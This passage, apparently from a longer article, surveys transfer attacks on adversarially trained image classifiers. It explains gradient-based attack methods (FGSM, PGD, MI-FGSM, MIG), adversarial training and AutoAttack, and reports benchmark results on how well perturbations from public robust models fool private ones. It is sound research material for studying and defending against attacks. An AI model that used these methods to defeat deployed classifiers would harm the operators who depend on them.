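# Transfer attacks on adversarially robust image classifiers

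## Transferred attacks, adversarial training and secured models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that recognised the original photograph gives the altered one an unrelated label. Researchers have known since about 2014 that deep neural networks have this weakness. They also found early on that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another with different weights, and sometimes one with a different architecture. This property, called transferability, lets people attack a classifier whose internals they cannot see. They compute the perturbation on a model of their own, the surrogate, and send the altered image to the target.

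The main defence against adversarial attacks has been adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbed images. Published results conflict on whether transferred attacks still work against classifiers trained this way. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the surrogate model, perturbation size and defence used in each experiment.

### The perturbation and its budget

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker wants a nearby image with as high a loss as possible. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred transferred attacks, put it this way:

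$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

The ℓ∞ norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If a pixel's red value is 120, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 may set it anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift that no one would see. With a budget of 16/255, the range is 104 to 136, about six per cent of the full scale in either direction, and a pattern of that strength can show as grain on a smooth patch of sky. The budget applies to each value separately, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

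Researchers who measure defences on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, mostly use a perturbation limit of 4/255, while those who design transferred attacks mostly use 16/255. Wang and colleagues use the larger limit, as do Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*.

### How the attacker computes it

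The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient holds one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value grows. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε. To first order, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by δ · ∇L. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the increase is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching gradient entry. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This sum can be large even though each term is tiny, because it has 150,528 terms.

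The approximation goes stale quickly, because the loss of a deep network bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The projection Π clips every pixel value back to within ε of its original value. Attack papers often call this update I-FGSM when it begins at the clean image, while PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget. Whether the ε limit has any effect depends on the attack's settings. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 inside a budget of 16/255. The steps add up to exactly the budget, so the limit never changes a pixel value. Liang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255, so a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after eight steps.

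Running an attack for more steps makes it stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the iterated version on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the single-step attack succeeded on 54.6% of images and the iterated one on 36.5%. The usual explanation is that the later steps overfit to the surrogate, exploiting quirks that the target does not have.

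MI-FGSM, the momentum version, is the standard repair. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts all the gradients on the same scale, and with the decay factor μ set to 1, a common choice, every past step counts equally. The accumulated gradient therefore reinforces directions that recur from step to step and cancels those that flip back and forth. In the same benchmark, MI-FGSM reached 99.9% on the surrogate and 57.9% on VGG-16, so it kept the strength of the iterated attack and recovered the transfer that iteration had lost.

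Most later attacks build on this loop. Input-transformation attacks average the gradient over randomly resized, shifted or warped copies of the image, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact alignment of pixels; Liang and colleagues raised success from ResNet-50 against a vision transformer called ConViT from 13.7% to 49.3% by adding random changes of perspective to MI-FGSM. Flat-minimum attacks look for a perturbed image whose neighbours also have high loss, on the reasoning that a broad region of error is likelier to overlap with the errors of another model than a narrow spike is. One of them, reverse adversarial perturbation, does so by solving

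$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} L(f(x^{adv} + n), y)$$

in which the inner problem finds the small nudge $n$ that would best undo the attack, and the outer problem makes the attack survive that nudge. (The "minimum" in the name refers to the attacker's own objective, the loss with its sign reversed.)

In all these comparisons, the attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies, though papers differ on whether to count images that it misclassified before perturbation.

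### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the target's architecture, weights and gradients, and runs PGD or a stronger attack directly on the target. A query-based attacker sees only the target's outputs, which may be scores for each class or just the final label. The attacker sends many altered images and adjusts the perturbation according to the outputs. A transferred attack requires neither the weights nor the outputs. The attacker has no contact with the target before submitting the finished image, so the defender has no series of suspicious queries to detect.

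Liang and colleagues state this last threat model strictly, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data. Experiments are usually less strict, because the surrogate and target have normally both been trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, often with the same photographs. An attacker facing a proprietary classifier with its own categories would start with less knowledge of the target.

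A perfect white-box attack would never do worse than a transferred one, because both search the same set of images, those within ε of the original. Real white-box attacks follow gradients, however, and some defences make the gradients unreliable without removing the adversarial images. The attack then fails to find those images, and the model looks robust. This is called gradient masking. A transferred attack can get round it because its gradients come from a different network.

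### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the objective its usual form in 2018:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above, applied to the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. This changes the weights, so the next batch needs new perturbations.

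*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a typical recipe for ImageNet, with five PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 4/255 and ten passes through the data. Each batch requires five gradient computations for the attack and one for the weight update, so it takes about six times as much computation as in ordinary training. The better of the two networks in that experiment, a Swin-B transformer, classified 74.36% of clean images correctly and 38.61% of attacked ones.

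PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the method proves nothing about perturbations that PGD did not find. A single FGSM step takes much less computation, but training with it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and its accuracy under PGD collapses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the fast base recipe avoided this collapse in only about half of its runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With an added safeguard, it avoided the collapse in all four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% at 8/255. It is therefore sensible to reserve the term *robust model* for a network that was trained with a multi-step attack and keeps much of its accuracy under strong white-box attack. A *standard model* has had ordinary training and no defence.

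### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) noted that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run attacks and report the remaining accuracy, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack is weak, the reported accuracy is too high, as it was in many papers on defences for years.

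AutoAttack was the response to this. It is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to choose:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack on a loss that compares the network's top scores and does not change when someone rescales them, which closes off one simple kind of gradient masking;
- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label;
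- Square Attack, a query-based attack that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and a single success on an image counts against the model. Square Attack also helps reveal problems with the white-box attacks, since a query-based attack should not beat them. Croce and colleagues found one model on which Square Attack cut robust accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. AutoAttack measured that model's robust accuracy at 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack thirty restarts. AutoAttack remains in general use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool.

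RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and anyone can download the models from its library. It uses budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, have random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack tests them reliably. This excludes many purifiers, which clean an image before classifying it. The maintainers also accept results from outside attacks tailored to a particular model.

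In the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the library, the top CIFAR-10 entry is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The top ImageNet entry is a Swin-L transformer with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. The standard models in both lists have 0.00% robust accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports higher maximum robust accuracies, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both from models that use a technique called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues list the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%, which are the safer figures to quote. The gap is probably because Bunzel counts only AutoAttack, whereas the RobustBench maintainers want the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

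Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Adversarial training of much larger networks on web-scale image collections has produced higher ImageNet figures than any on the list. The leaderboard models are also less accurate on clean images than standard models of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel found that the gap averages 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

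### Two meanings of "secured"

Papers on transferred attacks often report success against "secured" models, a term with a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a secured model is any classifier with a defence. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes five such defences: an adversarially trained network, a denoiser, a classifier that votes over noisy copies of the image, and two purifiers.

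In its narrow use, "secured" covers just three networks from the Inception family: Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Liang and colleagues still use it this way when they write of "three secured DNNs". They describe each one as an ensemble of three or four networks, apparently misreading the names. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists a defence of this type as a single Inception v3. The "ensemble" refers to the several other networks that supplied one-step perturbations during training. This training left the three models weak against strong white-box attacks.

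Because "secured" is ambiguous, a reader who sees that an attack "defeats secured models" may assume that it defeats PGD-trained networks, even though the experiment may have included none. It is better to keep the broad sense of "secured" and reserve *robust* for the models defined above.

### Four pairings and four views

Surrogate and target can each be standard or robust, and the four combinations test different things.

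| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard surrogate** | The usual setting of attack papers, with no defence on either side | Whether adversarial training keeps out an attacker who works from an ordinary model |
| **Robust surrogate** | Whether perturbations that fool a harder model also fool an undefended one | Whether robust models share the weaknesses they have left |

A surrogate is *matched* when it has the same defence status as the target, so the matched pairs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Wang et al. and Liang et al. both compute their perturbations on standard surrogates, so their extensive results fill only the top row. A real attacker could also use a robust surrogate, because RobustBench offers more than eighty robust models for download and loading one takes a line of code.

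Researchers have drawn four lessons from experiments in these cells. Some conclude that adversarial training stops most transferred attacks, because perturbations computed on a standard surrogate seldom fool a robust target. Others argue that this protection depends on the attacker choosing the wrong surrogate, and that robust models are vulnerable to perturbations computed on one another. A third group values transferred attacks mainly as a test for defences whose apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. A fourth group recommends that defenders train hidden classifiers directly against transferred attacks, since these are the attacks such classifiers are most likely to face.

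## The view that adversarial training stops most transferred attacks

The case for adversarial training as a defence against transferred attacks is partly logical and partly experimental. The logical argument applies to any surrogate, but it shows only that a transferred attack can do no more damage than the best possible white-box attack. The experiments have mostly used standard surrogates, and attacks transferred from those have done far less damage than this upper limit.

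### The worst-case bound

A transferred perturbation is one candidate for the inner maximum in adversarial training. Suppose an attacker has used some surrogate to compute a perturbation $s(x)$ for the image $x$, and no pixel value moves by more than ε. Then, whatever the surrogate and whatever the method,

$$L\big(f(x+s(x)), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big)$$

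because the maximum on the right runs over a set that contains $s(x)$. The same reasoning works for accuracy. An image on which the target is truly robust keeps its correct label at $x+s(x)$ too, so over a whole test set

$$A_{\text{true}} \;\le\; A_{\text{transfer}}$$

where $A_{\text{true}}$ is accuracy under the true worst case and $A_{\text{transfer}}$ is accuracy under the transferred attack.

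If a classifier has a true robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images, then for 600 of those images, no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. The classifier would still label those 600 correctly if an attacker tried a hundred surrogates, one of them a near-copy of the target, and kept the most effective perturbation for each image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They saw its main attraction as protection against every attack within a perturbation budget, whereas earlier defences had addressed particular attacks. If the worst-case loss is small, the defender does not have to guess which surrogate the attacker will use, and the same limit applies to transfer methods not yet invented. The limit depends on the budget, so robust accuracy at 4/255 does not guarantee any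 level of accuracy at 16/255.

The difficulty is that the measured white-box accuracy, $A_{\text{white}}$, is also only an upper bound on $A_{\text{true}}$, and two upper bounds on the same number can come in either order. If the white-box attacks missed a share $g$ of the images that some perturbation could fool, then $A_{\text{white}} = A_{\text{true}} + g$, and therefore

$$A_{\text{transfer}} \;\ge\; A_{\text{white}} - g$$

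A transferred attack can lower accuracy to at most $g$ below the white-box score. That score is therefore close to a guaranteed minimum against every surrogate if $g$ is small, but it guarantees very little if $g$ is large.

Mądry and colleagues' tables include a case where $g$ was very large. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 against single-step FGSM, and it overfitted catastrophically to that attack. Its accuracy was 87.4% on clean images and appeared to improve to 90.9% under white-box FGSM. FGSM perturbations transferred from a normally trained network with the same architecture cut its accuracy to 64.2%, and white-box PGD cut it to zero. Without the PGD result, transferred attacks would have appeared stronger than white-box attacks.

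There is reason to think that $g$ is much smaller for networks trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two datasets and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this small sample of images, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

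AutoAttack later provided a rough check on accuracy measured with PGD. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255. Measured accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, falling from 63.9% to 62.3% for a Swin-L transformer and from 38.7% to 34.1% for a ResNet-50. The largest drop was 7.8 points, from 48.8% to 41.0%, for a ResNet-152 with extra denoising layers. PGD alone had therefore overstated some models' robustness. AutoAttack may also overstate it a little, but a transferred attack could lower the measured accuracy further only by fooling the target on images it had classified correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

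### Mądry and colleagues' transfer experiments

The same 2017 paper also has the classic measurements of transfer to robust models. Mądry and colleagues used two ResNets on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. They trained each in three ways: on clean images, against FGSM, and against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They used independently initialised copies as surrogates, reasoning that networks with the same architecture are probably the worst case for the defender. The table gives the accuracy of the standard and PGD-trained networks under PGD.

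| Source of the perturbation | Wide standard target | Wide PGD-trained target | Small PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 95.2% | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Small standard surrogate | 10.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Wide standard surrogate | 0.0% | 86.0% | 77.9% |
| Small PGD-trained surrogate | 79.1% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| Wide PGD-trained surrogate | 79.7% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| The target itself (white-box, 20 steps) | 3.5% | 45.8% | 43.7% |

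The wide standard network lost all of its accuracy to attacks transferred from a standard surrogate. These attacks did slightly better than white-box PGD, which shows that PGD is not exact on undefended networks either. Attacks from the same surrogate lowered the wide PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.3 points, only about 3% of the 41.5 points it lost to white-box PGD. Attacks from a PGD-trained surrogate lowered it by 23.1 points, more than half of the white-box loss.

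Mądry and colleagues concluded from these experiments that training against a stronger attack makes a network harder to fool by transfer, and that larger networks are also harder to fool this way. The table shows a large effect of stronger training, but weaker evidence for an effect of size. When surrogate and target were both PGD-trained, the target's accuracy under attack was 57.7% if both networks were small and 64.2% if both were wide. But the wide target was also more accurate on clean images. The small target kept 73% of its clean accuracy and the wide one 74%, so most of the apparent gain in resistance comes from the wide network's higher clean accuracy.

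Network size mattered more for whether adversarial training worked at all. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn the task from clean images, but gave the same answer to every image after training against PGD. A larger network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, at least 95.4% under every transferred attack they tried, and 89.3% under white-box attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far larger than any used for photographs.

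*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* retested the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in 2020 and again found that transferred attacks reduced its accuracy less than white-box attacks did. Under an iterated attack at 8/255, accuracy was 70.2% with a transferred perturbation and 48.3% with a white-box one. The surrogate was another robust model, because the researchers had found that perturbations from less robust models rarely transferred to robust ones.

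### Newer attacks on one ResNet-50

Researchers have since published dozens of methods for making perturbations transfer better, so results from 2017 might no longer hold. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) pointed out that these methods had mostly been tested at large budgets against targets with weak defences or none. It ran thirteen attacks under the RobustBench protocol, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of 4/255.

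Nine of the attacks were transferred attacks in the strict sense, and all nine used one surrogate, a standard WideResNet-50-2:

- MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, and four variants of it. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation tolerates small shifts, and VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM correct the gradient using its values at nearby images.
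- Admix, which blends a little of other photographs into the image before computing the gradient.
- UAP, which computes a single perturbation for all images.
- GHOST, which randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections at every step, so that the attacker in effect has many surrogates.
- LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects forty sets of weights along the way.

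Two more attacks, BASES and TREMBA, were hybrids that started from surrogates and then queried the target. BASES used the target's responses to adjust the weight of each of ten standard surrogates. TREMBA trained a perturbation generator on four standard surrogates, then searched among the generator's outputs. The last two, Square Attack and SignFlip, used no surrogate and could send up to 1,000 queries per image.

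The first experiment compared two ResNet-50 targets, one standard and one adversarially trained, so architecture could not account for any difference between them. These are the success rates for the attacks that used surrogates.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.53% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 1.94% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59% | 2.30% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.66% |
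| VNI-FGSM | 68.00% | 1.85% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% |
| UAP | 8.89% | 0.98% |
| GHOST | 64.53% | 1.68% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% |
| BASES (with queries) | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.56% | 3.56% |

A few of these numbers vary within the paper. Another table gives 99.95% for Admix on the standard model, and LGV's rate on the robust model is 2.92% elsewhere, but these differences don't affect the conclusion. Years of work on transferability had produced large gains against undefended networks but almost none against this robust model. LGV beat MI-FGSM by 32 percentage points on the standard target, while the two were about level on the robust one.

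More computation did not help much either. Djilani and colleagues gave the two hybrid attacks four times their usual computation at the same 4/255 budget. Against the robust target, TREMBA's success rate rose to 5.24%, while that of BASES fell slightly to 2.56%.

Square Attack did better, with a success rate of about 16% on the robust ResNet-50. The paper's summary compares this with 79% on the standard model, but the text reports the 79% at a perturbation limit of 16/255, so the two figures may not be comparable. Square Attack uses the target's own scores, so it doesn't depend on how well a surrogate matches the target. An operator who relies on adversarial training to stop transferred attacks therefore still has good reason to limit queries.

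### Stronger targets

Djilani and colleagues then tested nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from about 25% to 60%. Three were ResNets with ordinary adversarial training. Four were much larger networks, either Swin transformers or ConvNeXts (a modern convolutional design), whose training also included heavy data augmentation, weight averaging and pre-training. The researchers added a tenth transferred attack, SGM, which gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the surrogate's skip connections. As before, the surrogates were standard models and the budget was 4/255.

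| Target | AutoAttack (white-box) | Ten transferred attacks, lowest to highest | TREMBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 0.86–2.27% | 4.06% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 1.02–2.92% | 3.56% | 16.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 0.93–2.78% | 3.22% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.19–1.04% | 1.34% | 8.90% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.16–0.91% | 1.14% | 8.71% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.18–1.07% | 1.47% | 8.56% |
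| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.21–1.14% | 1.25% | 8.65% |

The success rates in the AutoAttack column look low compared with the leaderboard, where the ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of only 34.96%. This is probably because they exclude images that the target already got wrong. The ResNet-50 classifies about 64% of clean images correctly, so a drop to 35% means that the attack succeeds on roughly 45% of those images, which is close to the figure in the table.

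On the ResNet-50, the best transferred attack fooled the target on 2.92% of images, and AutoAttack fooled it on 43.84%, fifteen times as many. On Swin-L, the ratio was about twenty-three to one. The worst-case bound cannot explain gaps this large. It only requires transferred attacks to stay below the true white-box maximum, and a surrogate that reached 40% on the ResNet-50 would have satisfied it. There were still many images that a small perturbation could make these robust networks misclassify, but perturbations from a standard surrogate nearly always failed on them. Square Attack succeeded on about a third as many images as AutoAttack without any access to gradients, so an attacker can find effective perturbations without white-box access.

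Djilani and colleagues conclude that a model's white-box robustness, which the leaderboard ranks, can stand in for its black-box robustness. They plotted AutoAttack's success on each target against the success of each black-box attack, and targets that resisted AutoAttack better also resisted the black-box attacks better. The slope flattens among the best models, however, and one leaderboard entry that combines a robust network with a standard one did worse against transferred attacks than its high rank suggested.

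The general conclusion seems fair, but it rests on only nine models, and they come in clusters. Most of the slope comes from the difference between the three ResNets and the four large networks. From the smallest ResNet to the largest, AutoAttack's success rate fell by almost eight points, but MI-FGSM's rose from 1.28% to 1.34% and LGV's from 2.27% to 2.58%. Three of the four attacks that query the target did become weaker as the ResNets grew.

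Attacks also succeed too rarely against the best models to show which of them resists transfer better. MI-FGSM succeeded on 0.56% of images against Swin-L and 0.37% against Swin-B. If the count covers only images that the target first classified correctly, that is about 22 images for Swin-L and 14 for Swin-B. The paper's error margins come from repeating the attacks with different random seeds, and do not include the random variation from the choice of the 5,000 images.

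### Transfer between adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues studied the ranking with a wider set of surrogates. Their benchmark covers 55 ImageNet models, and they had also trained the four large networks in the table above, so the two studies overlap. They used adversarially trained models as both surrogates and targets, attacked every target from every surrogate, mainly with VMI-FGSM, and displayed the results as a heatmap. The attack budget was 8/255, twice their training budget, so a model's accuracy at 4/255 guarantees nothing about its accuracy against these attacks.

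Models with higher white-box accuracy still generally did better against transferred attacks. ConvNeXts did best among the convolutional networks and Swins among the transformers, as they had against AutoAttack. This is useful support for using the leaderboard as a guide, because the tests used robust surrogates and an attack strong enough to reveal differences between the targets.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with four other attacks and found that the best attack depends on the defence. Adversarially trained models were weakest against plain MI-FGSM, while naturally trained models were weakest against DI-FGSM, which is somewhat weaker on the surrogate but transfers better. Liu and colleagues suggest that because a robust surrogate is hard to fool, an attack must be strong against it as well as transferable. If so, techniques refined on standard surrogates may be poorly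 suited to robust ones.

They also found that perturbations transfer less well between different architectures. This complicates the comparison in *RobustBlack*, where the only surrogate was a WideResNet, which is closely related to the three ResNet targets but less so to the Swins and ConvNeXts. Some of the drop from 2 or 3% to about 1% may therefore come from the difference in architecture, and the rest from better adversarial training.

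### The objection that the surrogates were wrong

When Djilani and colleagues moved from the standard ResNet-50 to the robust one, the target became harder to fool by any means, and the surrogate was no longer trained in the same way as the target. AutoAttack still succeeded 43.84% of the time on the robust network, which suggests that the first change cannot account for most of the fall in transfer success. Critics of the view that adversarial training stops most transferred attacks attribute much of the rest to the second change, and say that a standard surrogate is the wrong tool for attacking a robust target. Mądry and colleagues' table supports them, since the wide robust network kept 86.0% accuracy against attacks from a standard copy and only 64.2% against those from a robust one. *TransferBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates, similarly criticizes earlier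 evaluations for ignoring both the choice of surrogate and the performance of the attacks on robust targets.

Proponents of this view reply that robust surrogates help the attacker, but that most attacks still fail. When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacks robust surrogates, the highest success rate against Swin-L, the strongest target, was 12.55%. This came from BASES, which also queries the target and had reached 1.26% without robust surrogates. By comparison, AutoAttack reached 25.98% with full access to Swin-L.

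Adversarial training defeated the attack on 87% of the images that Swin-L had classified correctly. This result is less reassuring when compared with AutoAttack's, because the number of successful attacks was still almost half the number of images that AutoAttack showed to be vulnerable.

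## The view that robust models are exposed to attacks made on one another

A company that wants a robust image classifier has few methods to choose from. It will probably use some form of adversarial training, perhaps starting from published code, and keep the finished weights secret. On this view, the secrecy protects the company less than it might expect. Adversarial training removes many of a network's weaknesses, but networks trained for robustness tend to share the ones that remain. An attacker can look for these in a public robust model and exploit them in the private one.

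Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the Wang, Ge and colleagues who wrote the survey of transferred attacks) make the argument most fully in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They see a defence's robustness as depending partly on how it relates to other defences, and they draw three conclusions. Attackers can develop attacks on public models and use them against private ones. A defence that switches at random among several robust modules gains little if one perturbation fools them all. And a family of defences that resists today's attacks could fail together once someone finds a better attack on any member.

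Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, call this an ecosystem risk because the spread of adversarial training also gives attackers better surrogates. They want robustness tests to measure both how well a model resists attack and how well perturbations computed on it transfer to other models. Both groups attribute the shared weaknesses to robust networks' reliance on similar parts of an image.

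### Thirty-six architectures, trained both ways

Awad and colleagues collected 36 ImageNet architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets, EfficientNets, MobileNets and vision transformers. For the standard version of each, they used pretrained weights from the TensorFlow library. They trained the robust versions themselves with free adversarial training, a variant of the usual method that takes less compute. Free training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels, which updates the perturbation, and the gradient for the weights, which updates the network. It then repeats this on the same batch, four times in this case, carrying the perturbation over. The perturbation limit in training was 2/255, half the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

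The attack was MIG, short for momentum integrated gradients. Ordinary attacks use the gradient at the current image. MIG uses the gradients at twenty versions of it, from almost black to full brightness:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{20}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The attack then uses this quantity instead of the plain gradient in the momentum loop. Pixel values are never negative, so multiplying by $x_i$ leaves the sign of the averaged gradient unchanged and gives brighter pixels more weight in the running sum. MIG takes about seven times as long as twenty-step PGD. Awad and colleagues chose it because it transfers better between convolutional networks and transformers.

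Testing all 72 models against one another would have taken too much computation, so the researchers chose four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They perturbed 2,000 validation images, two from each class, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. Each cell for attacked images covers 32 surrogate-target pairs, and the averages for clean images come from the paper's appendix.

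| Surrogate | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made on standard surrogates lowered the robust targets' accuracy by 16 percentage points, and attacks made on robust surrogates lowered it by 51. Every attack from a robust surrogate left the target with lower accuracy than any attack from a standard surrogate did. The least effective attack from a robust surrogate left 27.80% accuracy, while the most effective from a standard surrogate left 38.85%.

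Awad and colleagues also conclude that robust models are more vulnerable than standard models to attacks made on robust surrogates, because these attacks left the robust targets with 13.16% accuracy and the standard targets with 26.58%. But the robust targets were about 14 points less accurate before the attacks. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 51.2 points for the robust targets and 51.7 for the standard ones, though the robust targets lost a larger share of their clean accuracy (80% against 66%). The evidence that robust surrogates work better than standard surrogates against robust targets is much stronger than the evidence that robust targets are more vulnerable than standard ones.

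An attacker would not need a large surrogate. Perturbations made on the robust EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters, cut the accuracy of a robust EfficientNetV2-L, which has 119 million, from 66.45% to 6.75%. Architecture also affected how well the attacks transferred. Targets kept 9.02% accuracy on average when both models were robust convolutional networks, about 19% when a convolutional network attacked the transformer, and about 24% when the small transformer attacked convolutional networks. Even the higher accuracies are far below what robust targets kept against any standard surrogate.

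The appendix also gives the robust models' white-box accuracy, which puts the 13.16% in perspective. These are averages for the eight robust targets under twenty-step PGD:

| White-box budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2/255 (the training budget) | 36.4% |
| 4/255 | 16.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.1% |

The transferred attacks had eight times the budget that the targets were trained to resist. A white-box attacker did more damage with less than a third of that budget. The robust models were also weak by the standards of the RobustBench leaderboard. Their ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, whereas the leaderboard's ResNet-50 keeps about 35% under the stronger AutoAttack. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which surrogate works best, but provides little evidence about whether attacks made on one robust model fool another within the budgets they were trained to resist.

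One research group trained all 36 robust models with the same method and budget. This isolates the effect of adversarial training, as Awad and colleagues intended, but it also makes the models more alike than a public model and a private one would probably be.

### Transfer at 4/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the view on stronger models and at a smaller budget. They used four robust classifiers from RobustBench: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B. Three groups had trained these models, and the ViT-B and Swin-B both came from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. The main experiments used a budget of 4/255 and 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly, so that existing errors would not count as successful attacks.

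They chose plain PGD, with ten steps of 1/255, because it has no features designed to improve transfer. They reasoned that if such an attack still transfers, the cause is more likely to be the models than the attack.

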